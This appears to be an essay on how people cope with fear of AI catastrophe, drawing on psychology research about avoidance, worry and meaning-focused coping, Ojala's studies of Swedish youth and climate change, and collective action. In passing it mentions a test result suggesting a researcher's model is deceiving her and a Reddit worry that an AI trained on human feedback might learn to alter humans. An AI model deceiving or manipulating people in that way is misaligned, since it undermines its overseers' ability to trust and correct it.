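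If the same holds for AI, avoiding the subject for a week after reading a frightening book probably helps, but having avoided it since 2023 probably doesn't. However, the short-term studies typically used electric shocks, unpleasant medical procedures or very cold water, while the long-term ones followed people with lasting pain or illness. Holmes pointed out that these are very different experiences, so the length of the stress may not explain the results. An earlier meta-analysis that Suls had worked on found the same pattern for physical health, but Roth and Cohen noted in *Approach, Avoidance, and Coping With Stress* that none of its studies had measured short-term and long-term effects in the same people.

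Later findings on avoidance are less favorable. *The association of coping to physical and psychological health outcomes* (2002), another set of meta-analyses, reports that adults who coped by avoidance, distancing or wishful thinking tended to be in worse health, while those who used problem-focused coping tended to be in better health. Many of these links varied with the type of stress, how long it lasted and how much control people had over it. People who sought support from others also tended to be in worse health, more likely because people in trouble look for support than because support makes them ill. Being in trouble may also lead people to avoidance.

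Studies that follow people over time help with this problem. *Avoidant and Approach-Oriented Coping Strategies, Meaning Making, and Mental Health* describes adults who had lost someone to suicide or an overdose. Those who relied more on avoidance had somewhat more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and prolonged grief about six months later (a standardised effect of 0.14 for each), with no clear effect on depression. However, bereaved people eventually have to come to terms with a death that has already happened, while someone who avoids thinking about AI catastrophe may never have to face one if the forecast is wrong.

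Whether attention or avoidance helps also depends on how much control a person has. Roth and Cohen cite a study in which people with asthma who paid attention to the start of an attack had fewer serious attacks than those who ignored it. Paralysed patients gain no such advantage from attention, and avoidance can make them less anxious and depressed. People who try to solve an unsolvable problem can even feel worse. *Adjustment to a Low-Control Situation*, Terry and Hynes's study of 171 women after a failed attempt at in vitro fertilisation, found that those who tried to manage the problem adjusted poorly, as did those who tried to escape from it.

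How controllable an AI catastrophe is depends on who is acting. One nurse has almost no control over it, a senator's aide has a little, and all the governments and companies together could prevent it by not building superintelligence. Someone applying research on individual patients would therefore advise most people to look away from a danger that people could control together.

Looking away is also different from trying not to think about something. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner, people told not to think of a white bear later thought of it more than people who had been free to think of it from the start. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a meta-analysis of 31 such studies, confirms that suppressed thoughts tend to rebound. Someone who wants a weekend off from AI may do better to fill it with other activities than to try not to think about it.

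### Young Swedes and climate change

The psychologist Maria Ojala has measured mood and action together in young people facing climate change, a threat that nobody can remove alone. She surveyed 293 twelve-year-olds in central Sweden for *How do children cope with global climate change?* (Ojala, 2012). She then asked 321 teenagers much the same questions for *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013).

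She asked them what they did or thought when something reminded them of climate change, and their answers fell into three groups. Some played the threat down, which was her measure of emotion-focused coping. For example, they agreed that the problem is exaggerated or that nothing serious will happen in their lifetime. Those who used problem-focused coping looked for information about what they could do and talked about it with family and friends. Those who used meaning-focused coping agreed that more people were taking the problem seriously, or that they trusted scientists to find a solution.

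The table gives the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. "None" means that the link could easily be due to chance.

| What Ojala measured | Who | Playing it down | Problem-focused | Meaning-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | Age 12 | −0.38 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| | Teenagers | −0.49 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Belief that they could help, alone or together | Age 12 | −0.39 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
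| | Teenagers | −0.36 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Anxious and unhappy feelings | Age 12 | −0.16 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| | Teenagers | None | 0.18 | None |
| Satisfaction with life | Age 12 | None | None | 0.22 |
| | Teenagers | None | None | 0.18 |

Problem-focused coping was linked to much more action and slightly worse mood. Playing the threat down was linked to less action and, only among the younger children, to slightly better mood. Of the three, only meaning-focused coping was linked to both more action and a more satisfying life.

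A way of coping that protects mood can reduce engagement, probably because it reduces worry. Worry is unpleasant, but it also keeps people thinking about a problem and looking for solutions. Among the teenagers, worry about climate change correlated at 0.55 with problem-focused coping and at −0.47 with playing the threat down. A girl who decides that nothing serious will happen in her lifetime stops worrying, but she also loses a reason to cycle to school. Meaning-focused coping leaves the worry in place (the correlation was 0.33) and adds some hope. Ojala (2025), in *Psychology and Climate*, quotes a student who tries to think positively because "Nobody can do everything, but everyone can do a little".

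Hope may also make action easier to bear. Among the twelve-year-olds who used little meaning-focused coping, those who looked hardest for solutions felt clearly worse than the rest. Looking for solutions made no significant difference to how children felt if they used a lot of meaning-focused coping.

The correlation of 0.70 partly reflects overlap between the two measures, because talking to friends about how to help counted as problem-focused coping, and trying to influence friends counted as environmentally friendly behaviour. The link between meaning-focused coping and behaviour was no longer significant once Ojala took account of the teenagers' values, knowledge, families, friends and other ways of coping, whereas problem-focused coping still predicted behaviour well.

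The questionnaire also counts disbelief as a way of coping. A boy who has looked at the evidence and thinks the problem is exaggerated gets a high score for playing it down, even if he was never afraid. Ojala argues that these answers regulate feelings, since the children who gave them felt a little less anxious and unhappy. But people who don't believe in a danger also have less to be unhappy about, so the correlation doesn't show whether the children were coping or just unconvinced. This ambiguity matters more for AI than for the climate, because informed people disagree much more about whether the danger is real.

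Trust can also be misplaced. One of the meaning-focused statements was "I trust the politicians." A person who trusts an AI company to handle superintelligence may feel as reassured as one who trusts an independent inspector, whether or not the company deserves that trust. Ojala says that teachers should not encourage naive trust, but her scale can't distinguish it from justified trust.

### Which comes first

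Twelve-year-olds who looked for solutions to climate change felt slightly worse, perhaps because looking for solutions made them worry. The link with low mood disappeared when Ojala held worry about the climate constant, which fits this explanation. But she notes that the result would be the same if anxious children worried about the climate, as they do about everything, and then looked for something to do. A teacher who encourages action may be making pupils unhappy if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, the pupils were already unhappy and stopping them from acting wouldn't help.

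The same doubt applies to playing the threat down. Doing so might make children feel powerless, or children who already feel powerless might play the threat down because they can't do anything about it.

The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* describes doctoral research that followed between 650 and 3,000 adolescents for up to three years. It concludes that environmentally friendly behaviour on its own can increase distress, since no individual can solve climate change, and recommends building young people's hope and their trust in what communities can do. But *Exploring the relationships between worry about climate change* (2024) reports that young people who felt personally responsible for reducing climate change had better well-being on average. Both could be true if feeling responsible is good for people who see their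 efforts making a difference and bad for those who don't.

### What people say about their fear of AI

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said in 2026 that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, even with clients outside the technology industry. She said she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. Mark Wilkes, another therapist Coleman quotes, coined "techistential dread" for the dizziness of not knowing whether the next advance will help people or harm them.

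These are honest, informed reports, but therapists see only people who seek help, and neither therapist counted how many clients were thinking of extinction. The only figure in circulation comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. Its *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans is anxious about AI, in an article that also offers coping advice. The article's examples of what wears people down include customer-service chatbots and unwanted app features, so the figure is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe.

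Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about addiction to chatbots. Of roughly 1,185 posts in their table of themes, 146 (12%) were mainly about extinction, alignment or AI acting on its own. One user was disturbed by the idea that an AI trained on human feedback might learn to alter the humans. About three times as many posts (39%) were about dependence on chatbots, recovery from it and related harms. That ratio mostly reflects the choice of forums, but they also found that fear was concentrated in posts about control, autonomy and technical risk. They measured fear with software that scores a post's wording, which can't show whether the writer was seriously worried.

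Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader essay from November, describes six months of scrolling through warnings about AI. The writer recalls putting the phone away with a familiar tightness in the throat, having accepted the anxiety as part of staying informed. But reading warnings is problem-focused coping only if it leads to some attempt at a solution. Otherwise, it worsens the reader's mood and gets nothing done.

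None of the coping research above involved people frightened of an AI catastrophe, so applying it to them is a guess. Researchers could start by measuring these people's distress. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's AI anxiety scale covers learning to use AI, losing one's job, AI getting out of control and humanlike robots, which is much broader than fear of extinction. Climate researchers are further ahead. *Psychometric properties of an Adapted Climate Change Coping Scale* (2025) includes a tested questionnaire for Canadian teenagers that could be adapted. A trial could then offer frightened people therapy for their worry, a place in a campaign group, or both, and compare their mood and actions after six months with those of people on a waiting list.

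### One man's methods

Yudkowsky has expected AI to kill everyone for longer than almost anybody, and journalists sometimes ask how he copes. He answered in a December 2025 post, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. As a fiction writer, he considers going mad as the world nears its end a cliché, and he declines to play that character. He also tries not to make the end of the world about himself. Finally, he simply decided to stay sane, though he expected this to be the least useful advice for most readers.

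Yudkowsky acknowledges in his title that the methods may not work for anyone else. They may not even be why he is sane, since he might have an unusually steady temperament and wrongly credit his habits. People who tried the same methods and broke down are also less likely to write about it. Still, his account shows that someone can combine extreme pessimism with decades of work and, by his own report, a stable mind. His refusal to treat the catastrophe as his own drama resembles meaning-focused coping, but without trust that things will turn out well.

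### The case for looking away sometimes

Roth and Cohen argue that attention and avoidance work best together. A person who takes in a threat a little at a time has time to absorb it and gather the strength to act. Avoidance is then useful largely because it makes attention possible later. Meindertsma's habit of sticking his head in the sand now and then fits this description, as would a rule against reading about AI after dinner.

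Breaks may be most valuable for people who work on the problem. Suppose one campaigner works 50 hours a week, thinks about extinction the rest of the time, and quits in exhaustion after a year. Another works 40 hours a week, forgets about AI at weekends, and lasts five years. With 50 working weeks a year, the first puts in 2,500 hours and the second 10,000. But if the decisive vote is six months away, the first will do 1,250 hours before it and the second 1,000. People who expect superintelligence very soon therefore have some reason to skip breaks, but if they are wrong about the date, they will have quit by the time the movement needs them most.

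Taking a break becomes harmful when it makes a person miss something they need to act on. A safety researcher can skip the news on her day off, but she still needs to follow up on a test result that suggests her model is deceiving her.

People also differ in how much they want to know. In one experiment that Roth and Cohen describe, people waiting for an electric shock could listen either to music or for a warning signal. Even when they could easily prevent the shock by pressing a button after the signal, 23% chose the music. When they could do nothing to prevent it, about half still listened for the signal. In another study, surgery patients were less distressed when the amount of information they received matched the amount they preferred. Advising every frightened person to read less, or every avoider to read more, would therefore be wrong for many of them.

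### When everyone looks away

Sensible decisions by individuals can add up to a disaster. Suppose a million people each expect that paying attention to AI would give them bad nights, which they would pay $100 to avoid. If they all paid attention anyway, their votes and letters would lower the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, with each person contributing an equal one in a billion. Someone who values her life at $10 million gains one cent from her own contribution, so if she considers only herself, she should look away. But if all million paid attention, each would gain $10,000 worth of safety, which is far more than the $100 they would pay to avoid the bad nights.

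Economists call this a collective action problem, and societies usually solve it by changing what people have to do rather than by asking everyone to be braver. Few people worry about aircraft maintenance, because they pay inspectors to check it. An AI regulator could do the same job for AI, and people could support one without feeling much dread.

Getting the inspectors is hard because enough people have to pay attention for long enough to get a law passed. That might take a few months of concern from many people and lasting concern from a few. The effort would be worthwhile only if the law reduced the danger, and a frightened public could demand a useless one.

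Avoidance can also affect other people. Someone who skips the news about AI to protect her sleep barely affects anyone else. But if she also laughs or changes the subject whenever a friend brings it up, the friend may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, as people did in the smoky-room experiment when the strangers around them stayed calm. She could say instead that she finds the subject frightening and would rather not discuss it tonight.
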